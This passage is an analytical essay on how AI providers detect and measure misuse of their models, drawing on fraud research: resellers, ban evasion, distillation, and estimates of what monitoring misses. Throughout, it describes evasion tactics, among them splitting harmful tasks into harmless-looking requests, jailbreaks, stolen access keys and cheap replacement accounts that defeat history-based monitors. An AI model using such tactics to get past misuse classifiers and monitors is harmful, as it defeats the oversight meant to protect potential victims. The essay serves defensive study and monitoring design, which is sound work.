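Resold access also weakens a ban by letting the group get a model's answers without an account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained its models partly on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. The vendors' suppliers had recorded the conversations of people who used Claude through intermediaries. Banning every account SenseTime controlled wouldn't have stopped that supply. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's conversations with American models.

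Distillation may also improve the alternatives. Anthropic says that when another laboratory copies Claude's abilities, the safeguards don't come with them. In its own research, a copied model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied answers contained little about those subjects. If the laboratory then releases its model openly, groups that commercial providers ban will have a stronger model to move to. In the formula, a successful distillation campaign today raises h for other kinds of misuse later. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning seems sound.

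Safeguards on commercial models still stop people who don't know about the alternatives or can't be bothered to set them up, and they matter a great deal where the best models can do things that open ones can't. They make the least difference for routine work that a cheap open model already does well enough.

For that kind of misuse, protecting the targets may do more good than monitoring the model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

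### Where to look after a ban

The first place to look is the provider's own service. A returning group usually wants the same thing as before, so the team can save a description of the operation's typical requests and search for similar ones from new accounts and on the provider's weaker models. For example, after Anthropic banned a buyer sourcing goods for Russian defense customers, it added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts.

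Resellers are easier to follow than secretive groups because they have to tell customers where to find their services. Vu and colleagues watched the Telegram channels of attack-for-hire services and collected new web addresses as the operators announced them. A provider could watch resellers' channels too. It could also buy access before and after a removal, as Thomas and colleagues did, to see how many accounts still work. Test purchases give money to criminals, so Thomas and colleagues agreed strict rules with Twitter and their universities before buying anything.

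The team should also find out whether several resellers depend on the same supplier. Among the seized attack-for-hire services, ten received 97% of the automated attack requests, some of which probably came from smaller services reselling those ten services' attacks. If access to AI models is similarly concentrated, removing one large supplier could cut off many resellers at once. Its customers would then all look for a replacement at the same time, which would probably cause a sudden jump in traffic to the surviving suppliers that investigators could use to find them.

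Other companies have to watch the places that the provider can't see. Anthropic shared its findings about the virology platform with the other affected AI laboratories. A useful warning would include when the ban takes effect and what the group was trying to do, so that the recipient can look for a rise in similar activity over the following days. The warning should go out before the ban if possible, because the virology platform needed only days to recover.

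## Measure whether monitoring works

A team that follows banned groups to their new accounts still knows only about misuse that someone has noticed. To work out what share of all misuse it catches, it also needs to know how much it misses. Medicare stopped over 99% of the payments in the catheter scheme, but a high success rate against one known scheme doesn't help much in working out how much goes unnoticed.

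### How much unemployment fraud was there?

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), US states reported identifying $5.3 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments between March 2020 and March 2023, about 0.6% of the benefits paid. In September 2023, GAO estimated the total fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits. If that estimate is right, the states had identified only 4% to 5% of the fraud.

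States count a payment as fraudulent only after investigating it, and they never investigate most payments. GAO instead selected a sample of payments, reviewed them and matched them against other federal databases. It also built a statistical model of claims and economic conditions, which it combined with the sample to estimate fraud across the whole system. It gave a range based on a 95% confidence interval to account for the size of the sample.

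An interval of this kind allows for an unlucky sample, but not for reviewers who mistake honest payments for fraud. Suppose that 10% of payments were fraudulent and that reviewers also counted 3% of the honest ones. The apparent fraud rate would be:

10% + (3% × 90%) = 12.7%

On roughly $900 billion of benefits, the mistake would add about $24 billion. GAO says it used several data sources and validity checks to deal with this uncertainty. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Labor Department still thought the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". But in Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, Seto Bagdoyan, GAO's director of forensic audits, calls the estimate "likely understated" because GAO didn't have a full picture of the fraudulent cases to sample from.

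Other figures for the same programs differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The lowest figure below is from GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* (2023). CBS News reported the Inspector General's count of suspicious payments, MeriTalk explains GAO's earlier estimate, and RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023) gives the Inspector General's fraud estimate. The $191 billion figure is from the Congressional Research Service (2023).

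| Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $2.2 billion | Payment errors that the Labor Department thought were likely fraud, without the emergency programs |
| $5.3 billion | Fraud that states had identified |
| $45.6 billion | Payments that the Inspector General flagged in four high-risk categories, such as claims in the names of dead people |
| Over $60 billion | GAO's earlier minimum, which applied a low estimate of fraud in the regular program to all spending |
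| $76 billion | The Inspector General's estimate, which applied a fraud rate of 8.57% to all spending |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO's later estimate, from its own sample and model |
| At least $191 billion | All improper payments, including honest mistakes |

The House Ways and Means Committee presented a private figure of $400 billion as a higher estimate of fraud, but AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (2024) describes it as an estimate of improper payments, a much wider category. Reviewers couldn't determine the validity of almost half the Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payments that the Labor Department classed as improper.

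An AI provider could produce a similar range of figures for its own service. It could count the operations its investigators have confirmed, the accounts its detectors have flagged, or every breach of its usage policy, or it could estimate misuse from a random sample. Any of these can be useful, but a provider that publishes one should say which it is.

### Why a rising number of bans is ambiguous

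Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the half-year before. That could be good or bad news, because the number of bans depends on at least three things:

bans = groups × accounts per group × share of accounts caught

In this made-up example, bans double for three different reasons:

| | Groups | Accounts per group | Share caught | Bans | Abusive accounts missed |
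| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| More misuse | 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| More replacement accounts | 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 8,000 | 12,000 |

The last row may not involve any additional harm. If the provider starts banning accounts in half the time, a group that wants to keep the same number running has to open twice as many. Bans then rise because monitoring has improved, even though the group may be sending as many harmful requests as before.

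Counting linked operations as well as accounts would help distinguish the second row from the last row, but it would not help tell an increase in misuse from better detection, since a better detector also finds more operations. A fourth possibility is that the provider is banning more honest users by mistake.

### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

The mix of banned accounts is no easier to interpret than the total. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (June 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Their main finding was that the share of actors with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, according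 to Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The score is the sum of the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

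The 832 accounts are only a subset of those Anthropic banned for this kind of activity. Guru and colleagues selected them because Anthropic knew enough about what they had done to match it to the database. That selection could raise the share of riskier accounts even if attackers hadn't changed. For example, Anthropic might have banned 800 low-risk accounts and 200 riskier ones in each half-year. If investigators gathered enough detail on 80 of the low-risk accounts and 40 of the riskier ones in the first half-year, riskier accounts would make up 33% of the analysis. If better tools let them document 100 riskier accounts in the second half-year, and again 80 low-risk ones, the share would be 56%, as reported.

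Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though there is no evidence that it did. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so an updated classifier might give the same behavior a higher score.

Some of their other results suggest behavior did change. Attackers' use of Claude to find valid accounts inside networks they had already broken into rose by 8.9%, and their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. These counts don't depend on the risk score, though they depend on which accounts the researchers could include. The changes are also much smaller than the jump in the risk score. The median actor used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

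The analysis is reasonable evidence that some attackers now use AI in later stages of an attack, but weak evidence of how fast this is spreading. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. They may well be right, but a rising share of riskier accounts doesn't show it, because that share can rise while the number of actors falls.

Anthropic could test the trend by scoring accounts from both periods with the same version of its classifiers. It could also look separately at accounts it learned about from outside tips, since improvements to its detectors would have less effect on which of those it found.

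### How threat reports choose their cases

A case appears in a provider's threat report only if the provider noticed the operation, kept enough records to reconstruct it, considered it worth investigating and decided to publish it. Operations that avoided every detector are therefore missing. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel of the detected operations, so it leaves out most routine misuse too.

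The filters can also distort how common a tool or technique appears to be among the cases. Of the actors in the 832-account analysis, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attackers may prefer it, but a coding agent also leaves a detailed record of the commands it ran, so accounts that used one were probably more likely to meet the requirement for detail. Only 6.5% of the actors used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, but others may have done this with tools that Anthropic couldn't see.

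Threat reports are still good evidence that something is possible. One well-documented case of an AI agent carrying out most of an espionage campaign is enough to justify looking for others. But the number of cases in successive reports depends as much on the authors' choices as on what adversaries do. Providers could make the reports more useful by stating how many operations they investigated in the period, how they first learned of each one, and how they chose which ones to publish.

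### Estimating what two channels missed

If a provider knows how it learned about each operation, it can make a rough estimate of how many it missed. Say that in one year its classifier finds 400 operations and outside tips reveal 100, with 40 operations appearing on both lists. The provider has found:

400 + 100 − 40 = 460 operations

The tips work as a test of the classifier, which found 40 of the 100 operations that outsiders reported. If it also found 40% of all operations, its 400 finds imply a total of:

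(400 × 100) ÷ 40 = 1,000 operations

So about 540 remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some of the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

With only 100 tips, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 800 to 1,300 operations. The bigger problem is that the method assumes being on one list doesn't change an operation's chance of being on the other. Adversaries careful enough to fool a classifier are probably also careful to avoid outside attention. If another 500 operations avoid both channels, the two lists and their overlap stay the same. The provider still estimates a total of 1,000 when the true number is 1,500, and believes it has found 46% of operations when it has found 31%.

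GAO's estimate may have a similar weakness, if Bagdoyan is right that fraud missing from the known cases made the figure too low.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the overlap:

| Operations on both lists | Estimated total | Operations found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2,000 | 480 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 460 |
| 80 | 500 | 420 |

If the overlap is too small, the estimated total is too high. This can happen because nobody realizes that two records describe the same operation, since a tip might name a phishing website while the classifier's record names an account. It can also happen if outsiders mainly report operations whose traffic the classifier never checks. The overlap is too large, and the total too low, if the outside tips come from partners whom the provider had already told about its own discoveries.

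For these reasons, 1,000 is best treated as a rough minimum, provided the team has matched the two lists carefully. It's still more informative than the 460 alone. A third channel, such as random review, would help the team check whether the first two tend to find the same kind of adversary.

### Time until an account is caught

How long an abusive account stays active is closer to what a provider wants to know, because it limits how much the adversary can do. Averaging this time over banned accounts, the obvious way to measure it, can make an improvement look like a failure.

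The average time to a ban can rise when detection improves, because it excludes accounts that are never banned. Suppose 100 abusive accounts each send ten harmful requests a day for 60 days unless the provider bans them. The detector catches 50 of them after two days and misses the rest, so the average time to a ban is two days. An upgraded detector also catches 25 of the missed accounts, each after 20 days. The average rises to eight days, but total harmful requests fall from 31,000 to 21,000.

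The average leaves out accounts that the provider never caught. A better measure is the share of abusive accounts that the provider bans within a fixed period, such as a week, or the number of harmful answers those accounts get in that time. To calculate either, the provider needs a set of abusive accounts found by means other than its own detector, such as outside tips. It should also measure time from the first harmful request rather than from sign-up, since a reseller may leave an account unused for months.

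### Time until a banned group returns

The time a group takes to come back after a ban has the same weakness, because the provider can measure only the returns it detects. If groups used to reappear within three days and now seem to take three weeks, the bans may be doing more damage, or the groups may have become better at hiding.

One solution is to report the share of groups seen again within 7, 30 and 90 days, and treat each figure as a minimum. For resellers, the provider can compare the date it noticed the new accounts with the date the reseller announced it had reopened. If the reseller had been advertising for two weeks before the provider noticed, the measured return time includes the provider's delay in noticing as well as the time the group took to return.

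### Test purchases and random review

The test purchases suggested earlier avoid this problem because the seller chooses the accounts. A provider could buy 100 accounts every month and record how many still work after a week. Buying the same products from the same resellers makes the months comparable. The people who ban accounts shouldn't know which ones the company has bought. The results apply only to access that is bought and sold, so they won't cover a state agency that runs its own accounts. A seller who suspects a test may also supply worse accounts than regular customers get.

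Of these measures, only random review of unflagged traffic can cover every kind of adversary, at least where the provider can read the traffic. It is the counterpart of GAO's sample, but a precise estimate is much harder to get for AI accounts. At a fraud rate of 11% to 15%, a sample of 1,000 payments should contain more than 100 fraudulent ones. If 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious, a random sample of 30,000 accounts should contain about three. Finding three would be consistent with a total of about 200 to 2,900 malicious accounts.

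Reviewers' mistakes also matter more. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the honest accounts as malicious, they will add 30 false positives to the three real cases, and the provider will estimate that it has 11,000 malicious accounts. At least two people should therefore independently review each account labeled malicious before the provider includes it in the estimate.

The provider can learn more from the same number of reviews by reviewing some kinds of account more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose half of the malicious accounts are among the 100,000 accounts that pay with virtual cards. Reviewing 10,000 of those would turn up about 50 malicious accounts, enough for a fairly good estimate of that half. The other 20,000 reviews, spread over the remaining 9.9 million accounts, would turn up about one. The provider would know much more about the misuse it expected, but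 hardly anything about the rest.

### Outside testing

In an outside test, the testers create the misuse, so they know how much there was. The provider agrees to the test in advance but doesn't tell its monitoring team when it will happen. If the testers run 200 simulated operations and the team catches 150, the catch rate is 75%. The testers can also record how long each operation lasted and whether the provider linked its accounts.

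The test probably overstates how many real operations the team catches, because an organized group that has been adapting to the detector for months is likely to hide better than the testers. For example, if the team caught 75% of the simulated operations and 300 real ones that year, the true number of real operations was probably higher than the 400 that a 75% catch rate implies. The test also becomes easier each time if the team learns what to expect, so the testers should change their simulated operations and keep some of them secret.

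Outside testers are also freer to report bad results. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as conceding that in its model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same applies to its threat reports. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given "employee-like access" to its models to three outside organizations, the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Model access helps evaluators test classifiers, but to check the measures above, they would also need a sample of enforcement decisions and the logs behind them.

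### Anthropic's pause on releases

Pausing model releases is one of the most costly decisions a provider can base on this kind of measurement. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as CyberScoop reports.

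The pause suggests that Anthropic holds its classifiers to a higher standard as its models become more capable. This makes sense because each harmful request that gets through may do more damage as models improve. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests might be acceptable for a model that gives attackers little help, but not for one that can carry out most of an attack by itself.

The statement CyberScoop quotes gives neither the standard nor the classifiers' results, so when Anthropic ends the pause, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the classifiers have improved enough or the company has accepted more risk. Anthropic could address this by committing to the standard in advance and having the embedded evaluators confirm publicly that the classifiers meet it. The evaluators could keep the test requests private, since publishing them could help adversaries.

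A pause on new releases also leaves existing models available, along with any weaknesses in their classifiers. Groups already misusing those models can continue, so a provider should keep measuring how much misuse of them it misses while it works on the next release.

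## Decide which lessons from fraud apply to AI misuse

The advice in earlier sections mostly treats people who misuse AI as if they were fraud rings, and some of them are. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned an organized scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that was trying to use ChatGPT to make its existing work more efficient. The comparison is less certain for a spy agency, a virologist or someone planning an attack alone.

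### What the settings share

Fraud rings and many AI misusers can try again after a failure, buy the identities they need, divide the work among specialists and move to another target. Repeated attempts leave a record of failures that a monitoring team can use, and sign-up checks can raise the cost of buying identities.

The trade in stolen AI access has its own division of labor. According to Anthropic, some criminals collect keys and login sessions, brokers sell them, and resellers use them until they run out. Adversaries can also choose among targets. OpenAI says threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model.

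But a person who uses one account in their own name for a few evenings may share none of these features. They have no other accounts to link, and a higher account price is unlikely to put them off.

### When one success is enough

A card issuer can treat fraud as a cost of doing business. Suppose it earns $5 million on payments and loses $1 million to fraud. If a new check would cost $500,000 and prevent $300,000 of fraud, the issuer can reasonably do without it. Public programs also accept some losses. Federal officials told GAO that they can manage fraud risk in assistance programs but can't eliminate it.

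Much AI misuse is similar, because a few thousand extra spam emails do limited damage. But a provider can't set the cost of an epidemic against its income from other customers. For harm on that scale, it needs to know the chance that even one attempt gets through. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

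1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful when adversaries learn from their failures. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption. In every row, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success.

| What happens over the 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| All are copies of one request, so they all get the same result | 1% |
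| The provider shuts the adversary out for good after 20 failures | 18% |
| Each attempt is independent | 63% |
| The adversary learns, and each failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance | 99.8% |

A provider that reports only that it stops 99% of attempts says little about the risk of a single success. It also needs to find out whether an adversary's later attempts succeed more often than its earlier ones.

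Adversaries can learn from each other too. Federal officials told GAO that fraudsters had celebrated their successes on social media, which led to more attempts.

### When harm takes many requests

Similar arithmetic can favor the defender if an adversary needs many answers to do any harm. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by an AI safety research group from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, assumes that a small team of non-experts would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon. In its simplified example, the weapon takes 100 requests and the monitor catches each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance that it catches at least one is:

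1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The provider could then ban the team and report it to the police before it finished.

This result depends on how many requests a team needs and how many teams try. If ten requests were enough, the monitor would have only a 40% chance of catching the team in time. If 200 teams each tried to send 100 requests, the chance that at least one would finish undetected would be about 70%. Redwood Research suggests that if more than three investigations into attempted weapon-building are open at once, the provider should shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable.

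It is again doubtful that the chances of catching each request are independent. A team that finds a disguise the monitor can't detect may use it for all 100 requests, and the monitor is then almost as likely to miss the last one as the first. The calculation also assumes that a ban ends the attempt, which is why the proposal includes a passport check. If the team could spread its requests over 100 cheap accounts, it might lose only one account and one answer each time a request was flagged.

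For cybercrime, the essay estimated that a provider might keep the damage below $100 million even if it answered as many as 100,000 harmful requests, since AI would mainly save hackers labor. That estimate now looks too optimistic. In one case Anthropic published in September 2026, AI agents did nearly all the work of an operation that copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. An agent calls the model many times during such an attack, so the monitor still gets many chances to flag it, but a reviewer who reads the flag two days later will be too late to stop the theft.

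### Adversaries who don't need a profit

The profit model doesn't apply to a government or political activist willing to operate at a loss. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used stolen keys to access Claude and target European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built dark-web services where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement. The aim seems to have been exposure rather than money.

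Governments commit fraud too, and GAO names the North Korean government as a significant threat to public programs. A state that commits benefit fraud is still trying to bring in money, so it has some reason to stop when a scheme loses money, but one that wants military secrets may value them far above the cost of the accounts it uses.

Adversaries of this kind still have budgets. Suppose a group has $10,000 to spend on accounts, and each account has an independent 1% chance of getting the harmful answer the group wants. At $1 each, the group can buy 10,000 accounts and is almost certain to succeed. An identity check that raises the price to $50 limits the group to 200 accounts, but it still has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the provider also improves its classifier so that each account has only a 0.1% chance, the group's chance falls to 18%. Against a determined adversary, raising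 the price of accounts helps most when a strong safeguard already makes each account unlikely to succeed.

### Seeing the plan but not the harm

A bank sees an amount, a merchant, a time and a place, while an AI provider can often read what a customer wants to do, how they plan to do it and what went wrong. For example, within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, the weapons group in Yemen returned to Claude to work out why the test had apparently failed.

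This view can also help the provider detect misuse earlier. Anthropic says it may see an influence operation while people are still planning it, whereas a social media company usually sees the finished posts. One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, had published at least 8,913 articles through about 70 fake news sites. Most of the content Anthropic found had drawn little visible engagement by the time it removed the account.

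Being able to read everything helps less if each request looks innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when prompts were checked one at a time, harmful tasks split into harmless-looking questions were much harder to detect than jailbreaks, which are prompts written to overcome a model's refusals. Anthropic saw the same weakness with an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer sent the work in small pieces over later sessions.

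Monitors that follow the whole conversation can recognize a harmful task that has been split into steps, but they may flag it at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that judged an AI agent's actions ranked a harmful split-up task above a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first flag in the useful period, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. In one test conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Most tests would count a flag at message 71 as a correct detection, even though it would come too late to protect the data.

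A bank can find out more after a fraud than an AI company can after a conversation ends. Cardholders dispute bad charges, even if late, and the bank learns how much it lost. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live, and has to rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to find out what happened.

An AI provider can borrow only part of the insurers' method. The European car insurer could calculate when an audit would pay for itself because it knew the average claim size. An AI provider rarely knows how much harm undetected misuse has caused, so it has to set its thresholds largely by judging how bad the harm could be.

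### Does "organized" still mean dangerous?

AI and bots can now let one fraudster work at the scale of a group, officials told GAO. Investigators therefore have less reason to concentrate on organized groups than they did when ten people could file far more claims than one. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who is behind a cyber operation, and that the main difference between state-sponsored groups and criminals is now their intent.

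The French-speaking activist is one example. Another is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates and targeted roughly 50 organizations. It used a lead AI agent to divide the work among many other agents, which would once have required a human manager and staff. These cases show that one person or a small team can now work at this scale, but not how many do.

Intent is also hard to use as a warning sign, as the toxin researchers showed. A monitoring team can more easily observe scale and connections between accounts, which still help against an individual who works like a group. For instance, the Iranian developer's free accounts were spread over 16 organizations with one operator each, so investigators had accounts to link.

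The lessons from fraud are much less useful for a lone person who plans violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described such a case in a letter to the Canadian government after the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's account, and the company banned it in June 2025 after human review. It didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

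Two accounts would hardly stand out for their scale. OpenAI's important decision was whether to call the police about conversations it already had. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it had banned.

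The number of people involved is therefore becoming a poor guide to danger. Persistence is a better guide, since someone who keeps trying after refusals and bans has at least shown determination. But monitoring for persistence will miss anyone who gets what they need on the first attempt.

### Four predictions from fraud

If AI misuse works like fraud, we should expect adversaries to probe before they scale up, banned groups to return, blocked activity to move to weaker targets, and specialist suppliers of access to appear. In the table, "strong" means several clear cases, "moderate" means one or two, and "weak" means indirect or ambiguous evidence.

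| Prediction | Commercial distillation | Criminal and state-linked misuse | Violence by individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversaries probe before scaling | Moderate | Weak | None found |
| Banned groups return | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Activity moves to weaker targets | Moderate | Moderate | None found |
| Specialist suppliers appear | Strong | Strong | None found |

The evidence on suppliers is the most convincing. Resellers serve AI laboratories, scientists and criminals, sometimes through the same accounts. Some also cheat their own customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Claude logins to sell to other resellers. Some suppliers charge nothing. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the account-pooling tools China-linked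 groups used or tried are publicly available, so a group can sometimes do without a reseller.

The evidence that banned groups return is also good. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February and the virology platform all came back. OpenAI reported the return of a probably Russian influence operation. The only case involving violence is Tumbler Ridge, and O'Leary's letter implies, but doesn't state, that the attacker opened the second account after the ban. These cases establish that some groups return, but not that most do.

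Zhipu's switch to models with weaker safeguards is the clearest example of moving to a weaker target, and the virology platform's use of more permissive models is another. But an adversary who uses several models isn't necessarily avoiding safeguards. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other models, perhaps just because it wanted videos.

Probing has the least evidence behind it. The laboratory that sent twelve thousand test requests before its main campaign fits the prediction very well, but it is a single case. In the nearest criminal equivalent, thieves check whether stolen keys work before using or selling them. That closely resembles card testing, but the thieves learn nothing from it about what a misuse classifier lets through. Probing may well be more common than this evidence suggests, because providers can report only the tests they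 recognize.

The column for violence may be nearly empty partly because companies have published few such cases, and perhaps also because a lone attacker has no need to probe a detector or buy accounts. Brown and colleagues give the example of the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT related questions, without directly asking how to build a bomb. Methods from fraud alone would prepare a team fairly well for distillation but poorly for someone like this.

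### Would safeguards or access rules do more?

Providers should arguably worry less about catching adversaries and more about what the model will do and who can use it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much practical help language models gave with these crimes. The models gave very little unless the tester used advanced jailbreaks. The two most helpful were open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by further training, which suggests that safeguards make a large difference.

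A safeguard can work on the first request without identifying the user. That makes it better suited than account monitoring to cases where the user acts alone or a single answer could do great harm. Redwood Research proposes going further by removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data. Customers who needed that knowledge would have to identify themselves and use a separate, more closely monitored model. Anthropic makes a similar argument for trusted access in biology.

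In the same study, Mai also found that breaking a request into harmless-looking questions produced more help than asking openly or using basic jailbreaks. An account's history can expose this tactic when the individual questions don't. Brown and colleagues tested monitors that track a user's earlier requests and found them promising, but these monitors need a stable identity to link the requests to. Monitoring therefore depends partly on access rules, because if adversaries can replace their accounts for a few cents, the monitor loses their history each time they switch.

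Mai's reassuring result also covers only the information that models provided in text, whereas many of the attackers in Anthropic's September report had agents carry out the work. A model may save a criminal weeks of labor even if it adds little to what they could read elsewhere.

The right balance depends on how the harm builds up. For help with biological weapons, strict safeguards and vetted access should come first, with monitoring used to find the cases they miss. Spam, resold access and distillation cause harm through volume, and many individual requests are indistinguishable from honest ones. A classifier strict enough to stop them all would block too many legitimate users, so assessing accounts and linking related ones is likely to achieve more.

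None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Redwood Research acknowledges that its proposals don't help there, and suggests that developers not openly release models that would make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defenses against such weapons are strong enough.
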